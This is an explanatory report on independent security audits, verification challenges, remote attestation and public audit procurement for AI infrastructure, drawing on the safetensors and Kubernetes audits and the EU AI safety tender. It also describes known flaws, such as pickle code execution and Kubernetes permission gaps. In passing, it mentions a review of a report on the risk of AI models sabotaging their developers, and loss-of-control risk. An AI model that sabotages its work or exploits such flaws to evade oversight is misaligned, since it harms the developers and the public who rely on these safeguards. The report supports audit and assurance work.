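# Independent security audits and verification challenges for AI infrastructure

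## What is examined, who examines it, and what counts as a finding

AI infrastructure is the hardware, cloud services, software libraries, access controls and monitoring that developers use to train, store, run and supervise AI models. In an independent security audit, people from outside the organisation examine a defined part of that infrastructure for a limited time, under agreed terms of access, and write a report. In a verification challenge, the builder of a system publishes claims about it with enough material to test them, and invites anyone to disprove the claims, often for a reward. Both practices come from general computer security. They matter for AI because the customers, governments and researchers who depend on these systems usually cannot enter the data centres or read the code themselves, so they have to rely on people who have examined them.

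The assessor can be a security firm, an accounting firm, a nonprofit, a government institute or a lone researcher. In contract work, the organisation being examined usually pays, and it has a large say in what the assessor may look at.

### The layers of AI infrastructure

Chips and data centres are the lowest layer of AI infrastructure. Someone who has physical access to a server, or who intercepts a chip before it is delivered, can alter the hardware, and software running on it cannot reliably detect the change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should check the leading AI companies, recommends that auditors at the strictest level run destructive tests on sample hardware to look for tampering.

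The cloud and scheduling software sits above the chips and controls which machine runs each job and which storage each job may read. Kubernetes, an open-source system for spreading jobs across a cluster of machines, is a common choice. Security failures at this layer often come from overly broad permissions. A single such rule can let an experimental job read the storage that holds a finished model's weights, the learned numbers that for practical purposes are the model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a checklist from an industry body, includes a review of Kubernetes configuration files for such rules.

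Audits also cover model files and the libraries that open them. For years developers shared models in pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, so opening a file could run code that a stranger had put in it. The libraries can also have flaws. Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models, made two requests when it loaded a model for the first time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, an attacker who changed the model's configuration between the two requests could run code on the victim's machine. The security firm Zafran measured the gap at around 0.3 seconds. A patch followed in May 2026.

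Inference services take in users' prompts and return the model's answers, and a flaw in that interface can leak the prompts. Failures in monitoring, the logs and alerts staff use to watch the other systems, are harder to notice. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) recommend testing in live systems whether the logs capture the relevant interactions. If they don't, an intruder may leave no trace, and the company will report in good faith that no intrusion occurred.

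A company's security can be strong in one layer and weak in another. Brundage and colleagues describe a developer whose public interface is well built but whose training clusters and weight storage are comparatively exposed. A thief who takes the weights can run them without any of the public product's safeguards, so an accurate audit of the public interface could still miss the most important weakness. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier AI companies that have already lost research-related intellectual property to theft.

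### Kinds of assessment

Five kinds of security assessment have overlapping names but differ in what the assessor sees, how long the work lasts and what an outside reader receives.

| | What the assessor sees | How long it lasts | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Code, documents and often the engineers of a defined system | Days to months | A list of flaws with severity ratings, if the client agrees to publish |
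| Penetration test | A running system, which the testers attack under agreed rules | Days to weeks | Often nothing, or a summary; the full report goes to the owner |
| Certification against listed controls | Policies, records, samples of evidence, staff interviews | A check at one date or over a period, then renewal | A certificate (ISO 27001) or a restricted report (SOC 2) |
| Bug bounty | Whatever an ordinary user or invited researcher can reach | Open-ended | Public notices for some of the bugs |
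| Verification challenge | Material that the builder releases for the purpose, such as software images and tools | As long as the offer stands | The claims and the material, so that the reader can repeat the test |

AI companies often cite SOC 2, a reporting framework from the American accounting profession. The core of a SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report contains management's assertion that it has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably, the accountant's opinion on the same points and, in some engagements, the accountant's tests and their results. A Type I examination covers the design of the controls on a given date. In a Type II, as the compliance vendor Secureframe explains, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively throughout a review period. *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*, a guide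 from the accounting firm Sensiba, explains that neither type is available to the general public because the report contains detailed system information, some of it possibly proprietary. For ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, outsiders see a certificate with a statement of its scope.

Gomez and colleagues note that frontier developers typically disclose such certifications on web pages called trust centres. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that the stated scope includes training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure, which suggests that it sometimes does not. The Journal of Accountancy warns that a customer who obtains the full SOC 2 report still carries the risk of relying on the supplier.

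A penetration test differs from checklist work mainly in that the testers look for failures nobody listed and combine several small weaknesses into a large one. Because they may be attacking a system in live use, the testers and the client first agree on rules of engagement, which NIST (2008), the American standards agency, describes as detailed guidelines and constraints for the test. Many contracts mix penetration testing with code review, and the label on the report is a poor guide to which took up the time.

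Bug bounties and verification challenges are also closely related. A bounty pays for bugs of listed types, regardless of what they show about the system as a whole. In a verification challenge, outsiders test stated claims, such as "the operator cannot read your data", and receive internal material that a bounty hunter would normally lack.

### One audit from start to finish

*Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) documents an audit small enough to follow from start to finish. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of AI models, designed the safetensors file format to replace pickle. A safetensors file holds a short header and raw numbers, with no executable content. Hugging Face, the image-model company Stability AI and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI wanted outside confirmation that the format was as safe as it looked, so EleutherAI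 hired Trail of Bits, a New York security firm.

An audit starts from a threat model, which describes the attackers a system should resist and what each can do. Here the attacker is simply someone who publishes a malicious model file and waits for others to open it. Larger audits treat threat modelling as a separate task. *OpenSSF Scorecard Audit is Complete!* (Wooste, 2025) reports that when the firm Ada Logics audited five repositories belonging to OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool for checking the security of open-source projects, it did formal threat modelling first and used it to guide the manual code review.

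The assessors examined one version of one code repository, written in Rust and Python, and asked four main questions. Could an attacker use the library to run code remotely or crash a service? Did the library check its input well enough when opening a file? Did its own tests cover hostile input? Was the format specified tightly enough that two programs would read the same file in the same way? The assessors had access to the source code and documentation. Two consultants spent two person-weeks on the work, between March 20 and March 24, 2023.

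They ran static analysis tools, which scan code without executing it, and read the code by hand, focusing on data validation and memory safety. They also wrote property tests, which generate many inputs and check that a rule holds for each. The rule here was that saving a model and loading it again gives back the original.

The assessors made ten findings during the week. They rated three medium in severity, three low, three informational and one undetermined, and none high. They rated the difficulty of exploiting each flaw separately, and the leading finding was medium in severity and low in difficulty. The library did not compare the positions listed in a file's header with the total size of the data, so anyone could append arbitrary bytes and the file would remain valid. An attacker could build a file that was valid both as safetensors and in another format, and two machine-learning pipelines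 would load different models from it.

Trail of Bits delivered the draft report on Monday, March 27, and went through it with the client the same day. The developers then had about a month to make repairs. On April 26 the assessors checked the fixes against the original findings, and on May 3, seven weeks after the kickoff call, they delivered the final report. Trail of Bits published it at EleutherAI's request, which means that the client decided whether the public would see anything.

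Repairs cover only what the owner agrees to change. The assessors recommended that Hugging Face eventually replace the JSON in the safetensors header, a loosely specified text format, with a custom binary format. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) reports that Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* page still describes a JSON header. An owner may have good reasons to decline such advice, since a widely used format is hard to change, but someone who read only the audit would not learn whether the owner followed it.

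Audits of this size are cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a nonprofit that arranges audits of open-source software, puts its average cost at about $74,000 per engagement. In late 2024 it joined Ada Logics and the funding project Alpha-Omega in an audit of 25 open-source AI projects. Korczynski and Korczynski of Ada Logics note that many of these projects serve as infrastructure for training and deploying models. Dahlgren and colleagues give the usual warning that their work had a fixed time limit and that nobody should treat the findings as a complete list of flaws.

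### Adverse findings and null results

People use "negative finding" to mean either an adverse finding or a null result. An adverse finding is evidence that a system fails a claim or requirement, like the appended bytes in the safetensors audit. A null result means that assessors looked for a kind of flaw within the scope and found none. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the sponsors' summary of the same audit, leads with a null result, reporting no critical flaw that would let an attacker run arbitrary code. When Brundage and colleagues worry that companies may soften or withhold "negative findings", they mean adverse ones. A medical researcher might well take the phrase to mean null results, because a negative trial in medicine is one that found no effect.

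Anyone reporting a null result should state its limits, as the safetensors audit shows. The eighth of its ten findings is that an attacker could run arbitrary code through the utility that converts PyTorch files to the new format, because the converter must open the old, dangerous file before it can write the safe one. The assessors left the severity of this finding undetermined, so it does not contradict the sponsors' statement that the audit found no critical flaws. But someone who read only that statement would be surprised by the finding, and by the assessors' own summary, which refers to "significant flaws".

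Brundage and colleagues offer a model sentence for reporting a null result, which states the length of the evaluation, the access given and what the auditors looked for. In their example, a three-week evaluation with API access (through the interface open to programmers) found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The strength of such evidence depends on how likely the auditors were to find the flaw if it existed.

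### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

Some claims about infrastructure concern a machine that the user will never see. Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to a server, but the server must decrypt the prompt to compute an answer, and an administrator with enough privileges could then read it from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory and blocks other software on the machine, including the operator's, from accessing it.

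This leaves the user with no way of telling a real TEE from an ordinary server whose owner merely claims to have one. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running, addresses that. Designs differ in detail, but the usual sequence runs like this:

1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
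2. At start-up the hardware computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the input changes. This is the measurement. Where software loads in stages, each stage extends the previous value, new = H(old ‖ H(next component)), with H the hash function and ‖ meaning "joined to", so the final number depends on every component and on their order.
3. The user's device sends a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot replay an old statement.
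4. The chip signs a statement that contains the measurement, the random number, the version of its own firmware and a public encryption key. The private half of that encryption key stays inside the TEE.
5. The device checks the signature against the maker's certificate, rejects firmware with known holes, and compares the measurement with a list of values for approved software.
6. If everything matches, the device encrypts the prompt with the key from step 4 and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

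Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors, so the protection must also cover those chips and their link to the main processor.

Attestation identifies the running program by its fingerprint, but the hardware will attest to a program even if it copies every prompt to a disk. Somebody still has to inspect the software and confirm that the published source code compiles to a program with that fingerprint, either in an audit or in a verification challenge. The user also has to trust the chip maker and whoever keeps the list of approved values.

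Assessors can use the same hardware. Brundage and colleagues mention trials in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute ran evaluations inside protected areas of Nvidia H100 chips, so that each side could keep its material private from the other. So far the trials have involved only small systems outside production.

### The AI Assurance Levels

The word "audit" can describe both a one-week review of a file format and a multi-year inspection of a whole company. To distinguish such audits, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. The level expresses how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how well the company performed, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that the company's safeguards are very poor.

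The levels depend heavily on access, which the field describes with three terms from software testing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines them for AI models. With black-box access, the assessor sends queries and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access covers the weights, architecture, training data and development documents.

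An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditors get black-box access to several versions of the system, can switch some safety filters on and off, and receive an organisation chart and written statements from the company, which they largely accept without checking. At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), they work for months with grey-box access, sampled logs, records of computing use and staff interviews. They rerun some of the company's internal tests and check that the model they are auditing is the one customers use. They would still miss hidden training runs and careful fraud.

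AAL-3, high assurance, is a multi-year engagement with white-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any system or decision. The audited company cannot fund it. The auditors account for computing power closely enough to notice an undisclosed major training run. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company is actively trying to deceive them. It adds hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several audit teams with no shared dependencies. Its intended uses include checking an agreement between the United States and China.

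They consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice. Among the first examples they name is a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They forecast that AAL-2 would be ready in early to mid-2026, with AAL-3 possibly following in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment in those two levels began soon. They guess, "with very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

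The scheme is a proposal, and several of its authors work at organisations that would sell or perform such audits. Its treatment of infrastructure is odd, because the auditor hardly touches the machines at AAL-1 and examines the chips directly only at AAL-4. Security firms already audit libraries and cloud services with full access to the source code, but their work doesn't fit naturally into the scheme's levels, because it assesses a component and the levels build towards a judgement on the company.

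### The developers' view

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives outside assessors three functions. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or following its reasoning from evidence to conclusion. Robustness work means applying methods the assessors choose themselves, including attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation means providing expertise the developer lacks, in biosecurity for instance, and the Forum says this is less about evaluating safety claims. A company could therefore report that outside experts took part in its testing even if nobody outside had checked its conclusions.

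The Forum acknowledges that reviewers who read documents see intended designs, which may differ from the system in operation, and that exact replication may be impossible where it would expose company secrets. Among the faults that reviewers find in safety arguments, it lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. But it holds that outside assessments complement internal processes rather than replace them, that developers choose when and how deeply to involve assessors, and that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, with particular protection for training data and model weights.

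Developers have reason to be cautious about giving assessors access. Each assessor with a login is another person a thief can steal it from, and the login may still work after the assessment ends. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, map six types of access, including access to computing infrastructure, against seven kinds of security risk. They describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access for fear of leaks while evaluators lack the information they need.

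The Forum differs from Brundage and colleagues on who decides how much access is enough. Brundage and colleagues accept on-site work, monitored laptops and strict confidentiality agreements as conditions of deep access. If a company still refuses without adequate justification, they want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as a financial auditor would with a client who withholds financial records. In the Forum's account, the developer decides how much access is enough, and an assessor who received too little can say so only as far as the contract allows.

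## Open calls for assessors: the Kubernetes audits and the European Commission's AI safety tender

When a developer hires an assessor privately, the two sides agree on scope, access and publication in a contract that outsiders rarely see. The maintainers of Kubernetes, the cluster-scheduling software, settle most of these terms in public. They have hired auditors three times through a request for proposals (RFP), a document that describes the work, invites bids and states the criteria for judging them. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the project, paid for the audits. Kubernetes is central to AI adoption, according to an article in The New Stack that CNCF listed in May 2026, so the audit results matter to AI companies too.

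The project keeps its three selection decisions, with the bidders' scores, in a public repository, Kubernetes' *SIG Security*.

| | 2018 call | 2021 call | 2024 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids received | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Code examined | Core project, version 1.13 | Eight components, version 1.24 | Popular components outside the core |
| Who scored the bids | Leaders of the project's audit group | Leaders of the project's audit group | The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which reviewed the results with the audit group |
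| Winner | Trail of Bits with Atredis Partners | NCC Group | Shielder |
| Report | August 2019 | April 2023 | In the project's repository |

### Scope and exclusions

In the first call (Kubernetes, 2018), the project's audit group asked auditors to examine the latest release of the core software, particularly its networking, cryptography, authentication and authorisation, handling of secrets such as passwords, and isolation of tenants (the groups that share a cluster). The auditors were to read the source code and test a running system. The group told bidders not to treat the job as a penetration test, because it wanted them to keep testing after the first successful break-in.

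The group excluded whatever the project's bug bounty excluded. One bidder objected that this removed parts that looked fairly central, such as Kubernetes on Windows, and the group confirmed that those parts were excluded. It also excluded the network plug-ins, deprecated features, problems specific to one cloud provider, and bugs in the container runtime (the program that starts each isolated job) unless Kubernetes had set the container up wrongly. Another bidder asked about a developer who had accidentally published a login key to the project's own systems. The group ruled that out, along with all other attacks on individual developers, although a real intruder would use such a key.

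The clause on tenants is probably the most important one for AI companies. The group asked only about "soft" isolation, where teams from one organisation share a cluster and nobody expects them to attack each other. Research teams inside a single AI developer fit that description. A cloud business that runs jobs for competing customers on one cluster needs stricter isolation, which neither the 2018 call nor the 2021 call covered. A cloud provider could truthfully say that Kubernetes has had several independent audits, but these audits are weak evidence on whether one customer can reach another's model.

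In the second call, Kubernetes asked for an audit of eight components and of everything that had changed since the first audit. The components included the scheduler and the API server, which receives every command to a cluster. The group said it was most worried about a stranger without credentials taking over one of these components, and about a legitimate user reaching resources outside their own namespace, the partition assigned to a team or application. It told bidders not to test on a cloud company's managed Kubernetes service, because they might accidentally audit that company's product. Developers who rent a managed service therefore can't learn from the report what the provider has added or changed.

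Kubernetes has no default configuration, so a finding means little unless the reader knows how the tested cluster was set up. Both calls required the auditors to document their configuration, get the group's approval before continuing, and deliver the configuration files for publication. Anyone can then rebuild the cluster and repeat the test.

### Bidders, questions and conflicts of interest

Only six firms could bid for the Kubernetes audit in 2018: NCC Group, Trail of Bits, Cure53, Bishop Fox, Insomnia and Atredis Partners. In 2021 the group running the audit opened the call to everyone. Both times it asked for CVs or sample reports from the people who would do the work. In 2021 it also required the staff named in a bid to serve on the audit unless the group agreed to a change. Without that clause, a firm could win on the reputation of its senior staff and then assign other people to the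 audit.

The group published its answers to bidders' questions, 18 of them in 2018. Some answers directly affected the price. For example, the group said that the eight weeks allowed for the audit limited only the calendar time, not the effort, so each firm could decide how many people to assign. When asked what would count as success, the group listed five goals. The first was a complete account of how data moves through Kubernetes, and the fifth was finding the most significant vulnerabilities. The group's leaders explained this order in Help Net Security's *Kubernetes security matures*. They knew that no budget would buy a complete review in one go, so they favoured work that would make the next audit faster and better.

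Neither call contains a conflict-of-interest clause, but the Kubernetes project's standing rules, *SIG Security External Audit Subproject*, do. Everyone who reviews bids must state in a comment on the audit's tracking page that they have no conflict, such as a job with a bidder or a financial interest in the audit. The rule covers only reviewers, so a bidding firm need not disclose, for example, that it also advises a company whose engineers wrote much of the code. The rule's examples also don't cover the situation of the 2018 leaders, who wrote that they had worked with the competing firms on assessments of companies where they had been employed. Such experience helps a reviewer judge a firm, but it can also favour the firms the reviewer already knows.

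### Time, money and publication

The 2018 call was open from October 29 to November 30, and the group planned to announce the winner on December 11. In 2021 the group instead kept the call open until two weeks after the fourth bid arrived. That call opened on February 8, and the fourth bid came in on June 22.

Neither call states a budget. This stops firms from bidding the maximum, but it makes bids harder to compare, since one firm may offer forty days of work and another a hundred.

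The publication terms are stronger than those in most private contracts. The auditors had to report urgent flaws at once and keep everything else confidential, and the group committed in advance to publishing the results once the project had dealt with any sensitive flaws. A bidder in 2018 asked whether the whole report would be published and was told it would. The 2021 call required a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the report with credit. It also required the auditors to record how much attention each component received, so readers can tell whether a component with no findings was examined at length or only briefly.

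One term of the 2021 call favoured the client by letting the group review the draft report and request unlimited changes before declaring it final. The call has no provision for disagreements, so an auditor who thought the group was softening a finding could only have kept refusing to make the change.

### How the group scored the bids

In 2018 each leader scored the bids from 1 to 5 on personnel, relevant experience and each piece of work the call had asked for. The totals were 149, 149, 144 and 135. The leaders had wanted to keep cost out of the process as far as possible, but they held further discussions with the two tied bidders and acknowledge that budget constraints played a part in the final choice. The public record has much less detail on how they broke the tie than on the scoring.

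The totals in 2021 were 165, 163, 124 and 108. The criteria in the decision don't quite match those in the call. For instance, the leaders gave marks for a proposed threat model, which the call does not list as a deliverable. There is no sign that this changed the result, but it could have, since only two points separated the top two bids.

OSTIF scored the bids in the third round out of 100 on openness, scope, expertise, cost, past performance and documentation quality. One bid scored 100, the runner-up scored 92, and two bids scored zero. The published decision doesn't include how the criteria were weighted or why two bids scored zero.

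Weights can decide a contract. In the following example the firms and all the numbers are invented. A buyer gives each bid an expertise score out of 100 and converts its price into a score with a simple formula:

price score = 100 × (lowest price ÷ this bid's price)

total = w × expertise + (1 − w) × price score

where w is the weight on expertise.

| Invented bid | Expertise | Price | Price score | Total at w = 0.7 | Total at w = 0.6 |
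|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 90 | $200,000 | 60 | **81** | 78 |
| Firm B | 70 | $120,000 | 100 | 79 | **82** |

Firm A wins if expertise carries 70 per cent of the weight, and Firm B wins if it carries 60 per cent. They tie at two thirds. A buyer who sets the weights after opening the bids can therefore pick the winner while appearing to follow a formula.

The formula's second weakness is that a losing bid can change which firm wins. Suppose Firm C, with an expertise score of 30, offers to do the job for $60,000. Because C is now the cheapest, A's price score drops to 30 and B's to 50, and B's lead over A on price shrinks from 40 points to 20. At w = 0.6 the totals become 66 for A, 62 for B and 58 for C, so A wins the contract that B would have won without C's bid. A buyer can prevent this by fixing the price scale beforehand, or by rejecting bids below a minimum expertise score before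 calculating the price scores.

Some buyers give price almost no weight. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sought a reviewer for the risk assessment methods of the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its tender, *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*, gave technical quality a weighting of 100. The offers ranged from £63,542.92 to £64,000, a difference of less than one per cent, so price could hardly have distinguished them anyway.

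### What the auditors found

CNCF published the first Kubernetes audit on August 6, 2019. Packt Hub's *CNCF-led open source Kubernetes security audit reveals 37 flaws in Kubernetes cluster* gives the number of flaws as 37, while a SiliconANGLE headline in CNCF's press listing gives 34. Five were high severity, according to Snyk's *Kubernetes open sourced their security audit what can we learn*. Users could get around a policy that restricted what containers may do. Kubernetes had no good way to revoke a certificate, and it did not authenticate some encrypted connections. A timing flaw affected how it moved running processes, and an earlier patch had failed to fix a vulnerability in the file-copying command.

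NCC Group tested Kubernetes 1.24 between May 9 and June 10, 2022, with nine consultants and 97 person-days of work. Smart, Turnbull and colleagues (2023) reported 19 findings in *Kubernetes 1.24 Security Audit*. They rated six medium, nine low and four informational, and none critical or high. Thirteen findings concerned the API server, two the kubelet (the agent that runs on each machine) and four the overall design.

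Several findings bear on the protection of model weights. Kubernetes administrators can write rules that grant access but not rules that deny it, so if a broad rule lets a group of users read a storage area, nobody can exclude one member without rewriting the rule. Smart and colleagues rated this medium and linked it to a large number of authorisation problems in real deployments. Another finding, rated low, is that the logs record a user's name but not how the user proved their identity. An intruder who compromises the authority that signs user certificates can make one in the name of a system component, and the log entries will look like that component's normal activity.

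The fall from five high-severity findings to none may reflect progress, but different firms audited different versions of Kubernetes. NCC Group's ratings also combine the possible damage with the difficulty of the attack and the number of people exposed, which is how flaws that let a well-placed user become administrator of a whole cluster could be rated no higher than medium.

Accounts of the repairs conflict somewhat. Chris Aniszczyk, CNCF's chief technology officer, said in 2019 that the project had addressed all the highly severe issues, according to Cloud Native Now's *CNCF Completes Kubernetes Cybersecurity Audit*. Smart and colleagues observed that "a number of findings" from that audit remained open or unfixed. Both statements can be true if the open findings were minor, or if "addressed" sometimes meant adding a warning to the documentation. Neither call asked for a retest, the check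 after repair that Trail of Bits performed on safetensors, so the open findings were left for the next auditors to notice about three years later.

*Open sourcing the Kubernetes security audit* (CNCF, 2019) presented a public audit as a good test of how a project manages its vulnerabilities, and Aniszczyk and Lejano (2023) used nearly the same words when announcing the second audit. By CNCF's own standard, the lingering findings count against the project's process for managing vulnerabilities, which is arguably more useful to know than another bug in the API server.

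OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (2026) gives the third audit's scope as popular components outside the core, so the 2022 audit is still the most recent of the three to cover the scheduler and the API server.

### The European Commission's tender

In May 2025 the European Commission opened a public tender for technical assistance on AI safety, covering risk modelling and evaluations of AI models. None of the work described below is a security audit of machines or software, but the tender shows how a government buys outside expertise on AI, through formal procurement and with a much larger budget than the Kubernetes calls.

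MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports that the tender was worth €9 million and divided into six lots that firms could bid on. Five of the lots each cover one category of risk, which BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; offensive hacking; loss of control over AI systems; harmful manipulation; and wider damage to society, such as the erosion of democratic processes. Bids were due on August 25, nearly four months after the notice. The contractors support the Commission's AI Office, which oversees the providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

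According to the European Commission's tender text, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the winners hold workshops with the AI Office to work out risk scenarios and thresholds, and they build new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. Keeping the tools private is the opposite of the Kubernetes terms, but there is a good reason to do it, because a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass them. It will also make it hard for outside researchers to tell whether the tools are any good.

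A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, won Lot 1, on CBRN threats. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the consortium will produce threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio (2026), another member, names SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights among its partners. It says this is its second large government contract for such evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its announcement came on February 3, 2026, nine months after the tender opened.

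### Whether open calls are worth it

In an open call, firms bid for the same job. They all receive the same description and the same answers to questions, so a good question from one firm improves every bid. The Kubernetes bids were only partly for the same job, because the calls fixed neither a budget nor an amount of effort.

An open call also leaves a record of what the buyer wanted before anyone knew the results. The eight components listed in the NCC Group report match those in the 2021 call, and if one had been dropped, a reader could have noticed and asked why. The 2018 call is a poorer record because it describes the whole core of Kubernetes and version 1.12, while the auditors examined version 1.13 and, as Cloud Native Now reports, narrowed their focus to eight components.

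The most obvious drawback is delay. The 2021 audit took 26 months from the opening of the call to the publication of the report, and testing took only about five weeks of that. The open call did not cause all of the delay. The group waited more than four months for a fourth bid. Almost nine more months passed between the planned selection date and the first day of testing, which the group attributes to the extended call and contract negotiations. Publication took another ten months after testing ended. A private contract might have avoided the wait for a fourth bid and perhaps some of the delay before testing, but it probably would not have sped up publication. The 2018 call, restricted to six invited firms, led to a published report in a little over nine months.

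Long delays also make a report out of date. Kubernetes went from version 1.12 to 1.24 between the first call and the second round of tests, with a new version roughly every three and a half months, so many readers in April 2023 were probably running code that NCC Group had never seen. The wait between finding a flaw and repairing it has also become more dangerous. Greg Castle, who works on Kubernetes at Google, wrote on the CNCF site in April 2026 that AI models now let non-experts find real vulnerabilities with little effort. Somebody else may therefore find a flaw while the maintainers are still discussing the auditor's finding.

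Few firms can do this work, and opening the call to everyone did not produce more of them. Six invitations in 2018 led to four bids, after one firm dropped out and two joined forces. The unrestricted call in 2021 also drew four, and only because the group kept waiting. The third round drew seven bids, five of them serious, judging by their scores. The same firms also keep appearing. Trail of Bits audited both safetensors and Kubernetes, and Shielder has audited Kubernetes and several related projects. If the pool is this small, an open call mostly ranks firms that the buyer could have contacted directly.

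The objection that open calls disclose too much is stronger for some buyers than for others. A call that lists components, feared attacks and exclusions gives an attacker a rough map of the system, but it reveals little extra about Kubernetes, whose source code is already public. A private AI developer would give away much more by describing how its training clusters and weight storage fit together, which is one reason AI developers usually pick their assessors directly. A developer could instead publish the criteria, general scope and publication terms, and show the technical details only to shortlisted firms that have signed a confidentiality agreement. That would preserve much of the value of the public record. Companies that object to open calls on security grounds should explain why they don't do at least this much.

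### Buying audits for projects without a procurement office

Kubernetes has volunteers who have written and judged audit proposals professionally. Most open-source projects have no such volunteers, and OSTIF, with a team of four, does the job for them. It defines the scope with the maintainers, collects and scores bids, tracks the fixes, publishes the report and mediates disputes. OSTIF puts its overhead at 13 per cent of its 2025 audit funding, with the other 87 per cent going to auditing and administration.

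The money comes from sponsors such as CNCF, which spent more than $500,000 on its projects' security in 2025. According to OSTIF, a CNCF project must undergo a security audit before it can move from the "incubating" to the "graduated" maturity level. Users often take graduation as a sign that software is ready for serious use, so even maintainers who dislike the idea of an audit have a reason to accept one.

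In early 2026, for example, two Shielder researchers spent 35 person-days auditing Inspektor Gadget, a set of tools for watching what happens inside Kubernetes clusters, according to OSTIF's *Inspektor Gadget Audit Complete*. They built a threat model with the maintainers and read the code by hand and with AI assistance. They also attacked the software in three test environments modelled on the ways people deploy it, according to CNCF's *Inspektor Gadget results from the first security audit* (2026). They found three vulnerabilities, two medium and one low, and the maintainers patched all three. The scope left out the validator for eBPF, the technology that lets the tool run its own small programs inside the Linux kernel, so the audit assumed that this mechanism was safe.

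OSTIF also arranged an audit of Volcano, a scheduler that many organisations add to Kubernetes for large batch jobs such as AI training. The auditors reported ten findings, one of high severity and five of medium severity. They also connected the project to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source programs with malformed input. This testing continues after the audit ends, which partly answers the complaint that an audit describes a single version.

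This arrangement improves on the first two Kubernetes calls most in its follow-up on repairs. After an audit of Karmada, which manages applications across several clusters, OSTIF's *Karmada Audit Complete* reported verified fixes for all six findings and named the version that contains them. For 2025, OSTIF counts 112 findings in CNCF projects and says that maintainers fixed every one of medium severity or above and 95 per cent of the rest. These are OSTIF's own figures, and it depends on sponsors who like to see high numbers. However, it publishes the audit reports, so a sceptical reader can check a sample of them against the code.

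## Commissioned audits of private AI services at Google and WhatsApp

Phones lack the computing power to run the largest AI models, so an app that uses one has to send the user's text to a data centre. Google and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, have each built a cloud service designed to hide this text even from the company's own staff. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promises that no one, "including Meta and WhatsApp", can access the messages. Google aims to make data sent to its service, Private AI Compute, as private as data that never leaves the phone.

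Both services run most of their software inside TEEs, and both companies hired outside firms to test the design. NCC Group, which did the second Kubernetes audit, assessed both services in 2025. Trail of Bits, which audited safetensors, examined WhatsApp's service at about the same time, so readers can compare two firms' findings on the same service.

### Private AI Compute

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) traces a request from the phone to Google's TPUs, its custom AI chips, and back.

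| Stage | What happens there | What NCC Group examined |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | The app encrypts the user's data and sends it | The encryption library's code, but not the phone apps |
| Issuance server | Google checks that the phone is genuine and signs an anonymous token | Google's documents and walkthroughs |
| Relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly | The relay hides the phone's internet address from Google | Google's documents and walkthroughs |
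| Frontend server, in a TEE | The request enters Google's system | All of the server's code, but not the AMD platform that provides the TEE |
| Orchestration server, in a TEE | The server picks the chips for the job | Architecture, encrypted links, crash settings, outbound permissions |
| TPU platform | The model reads the data and writes an answer | Architecture, encrypted links, crash settings, outbound permissions |
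| Safety server, in a TEE | A filter checks the answer against Google's policies | Architecture |

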